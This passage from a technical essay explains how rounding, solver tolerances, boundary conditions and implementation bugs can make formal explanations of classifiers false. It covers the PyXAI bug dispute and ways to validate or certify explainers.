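- In a kernel machine, the computer's exponential function is itself an approximation, and the score may add up thousands of such terms.
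- In a neural network, each layer multiplies the errors of the previous one by its weights. Networks also often run in 32-bit arithmetic, where a single rounding error can be about 500 million times as large as in 64-bit.
- Boosted trees add decimal scores, so rounding can decide a near-tie.
- A forest with majority voting only counts votes. But scikit-learn rounds the inputs to 32 bits before the trees test them, which can move a value that is just above a threshold onto it.

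Solvers add their own errors. A linear programming solver typically accepts solutions that break a constraint by up to about a millionth. For ReLU networks, solvers often rewrite "if z = 1, then y ≤ 0" as y ≤ M(1 − z), where M is a large number. If M is 1,000 and the solver accepts 0.99999 as 1, a unit that should be off can output 0.01. These tolerances mostly produce false counterexamples, which make explanations longer but not wrong.

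A verifier can also miss real counterexamples. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard studied image classifiers that a MILP-based verifier had declared robust around certain images. They found altered images within the permitted distance that the networks misclassified when run. A deletion algorithm that relied on that verifier could free pixels it should have kept.

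Solvers that calculate with exact fractions make no rounding errors themselves, but their proofs apply to the model computed exactly, while the user runs it with rounding.

### Scores exactly on the boundary

Linear programs cannot express strict inequalities. If a classifier answers +1 only when the score is above zero, a counterexample to the answer −1 is an input with a score above zero, and a linear program can only approximate that condition. Requiring a score of at least 0 misses no counterexamples, though it may report an input on the boundary that isn't one. Requiring a score of at least 0.001 would miss a counterexample that scores 0.0005, so the explanation may be false.

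The loan example in PyXAI's documentation has a slip of this kind. The text gives the condition as an income above 20,000 dollars, but the code tests for at least 20,000. An applicant who earns exactly 20,000 and has no permanent job would be refused under the rule in the text but approved by the code.

Timeouts call for similar care, because code that treats "no counterexample found" as "none exists" would return false explanations for precisely the hardest queries.

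### Bugs in a published explainer

Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested PyXAI in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). They reported that some of its explanations did not guarantee the prediction, and that a larger number did but contained unnecessary features. All four have worked on competing methods for explaining tree ensembles.

PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* and acknowledged one bug. When the trees of a two-class forest split evenly (the counterpart of a score of exactly zero), the library applied the wrong tie-break rule and sometimes returned false explanations. They have fixed the bug, and say such cases do not look frequent and would probably be rarer still with more trees.

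They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. Their example is a forest that answers "yes" for anyone aged over 5 and up to 30, and for anyone over 5 who has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the study's definition allows only one minimal explanation, "age = 25". PyXAI builds its explanations from the forest's own conditions and finds two:

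- over 5 and at most 30
- over 5 and not vaccinated

The study would count the vaccine as an unnecessary feature because age alone is enough. But the explanation that mentions the vaccine also covers an unvaccinated 60-year-old, which "age = 25" does not. Range explanations involve the same conflict between using few features and covering many cases, and neither preference is wrong.

Some of the incorrect explanations of how a prediction could change arose, the reply says, because the testers had not switched on the library's rules for how conditions are connected, such as "over 30" implying "over 5". According to PyXAI, these rules are crucial for correct results. A user who leaves them out can therefore get incorrect explanations even when the software works as designed. The functions for coverage-based explanations are safer in this respect because they stop with an error message if the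 user has not supplied the feature types.

An explainer also has to read the trained model correctly. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, a later version fixed prediction errors that appeared when XGBoost changed how it handles one of its settings. Before the fix, the library could have been explaining a slightly different model from the one the user had trained.

Errors also occur with simple models and mature solvers. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that a published method for deciding whether two decision trees always agree can give wrong answers, depending on how it is implemented. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* describes a test that ran millions of generated problems through 43 MaxSAT solvers from recent competitions. In 100 hours, it found previously unknown failures in almost all of them, including crashes and incorrect bounds on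 the best solution. The exact method for boosted trees depends on such bounds. If a solver reports too low a maximum for a rival class, the explainer will accept a false explanation.

### Checking the explainer

Marques-Silva writes that formal guarantees "only matter if the implemented explainers can be validated for bugs". Checking a finished explanation takes much less work than computing one. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) points out that a single solver call can determine whether the explanation is sufficient. Checking that it is minimal takes one more call for each listed feature. The check should use a different solver and separately written constraints, because an error in shared code would go unnoticed.

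Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it, whereas a result of "no counterexample" needs a proof that another program can verify. Many SAT solvers can produce such a proof, but it shows only that the formula has no solution, and the formula may still describe the wrong model. The MaxSAT tests also found failures in three solvers that produce these proofs.

A more ambitious approach is to prove the explainer itself correct. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023), Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove algorithms correct for explaining monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. They generated the explainer's code from the proofs. Contet, Defourné and Hurault extended the work to listing the explanations of monotonic classifiers in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*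 (2025).

Explaining a monotonic classifier's prediction doesn't require a solver. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, the program runs the model twice, once with all the features outside it at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both inputs get the predicted class, so does every input in between.

A linear classifier becomes monotonic once the features with negative weights are reversed. It remains monotonic if it can abstain, with abstention ranked between −1 and +1. Rounding also preserves monotonicity if the program always adds the terms in the same order, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Running the actual classifier on those two inputs therefore gives a guarantee about the software as well as the mathematics.

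Kernel machines, forests and neural networks are not monotonic in general, so this check does not apply to them. XGBoost can train boosted trees that are monotonic in chosen features. If a bank could accept that restriction for every feature, it could replace each MaxSAT query with two runs of the model.
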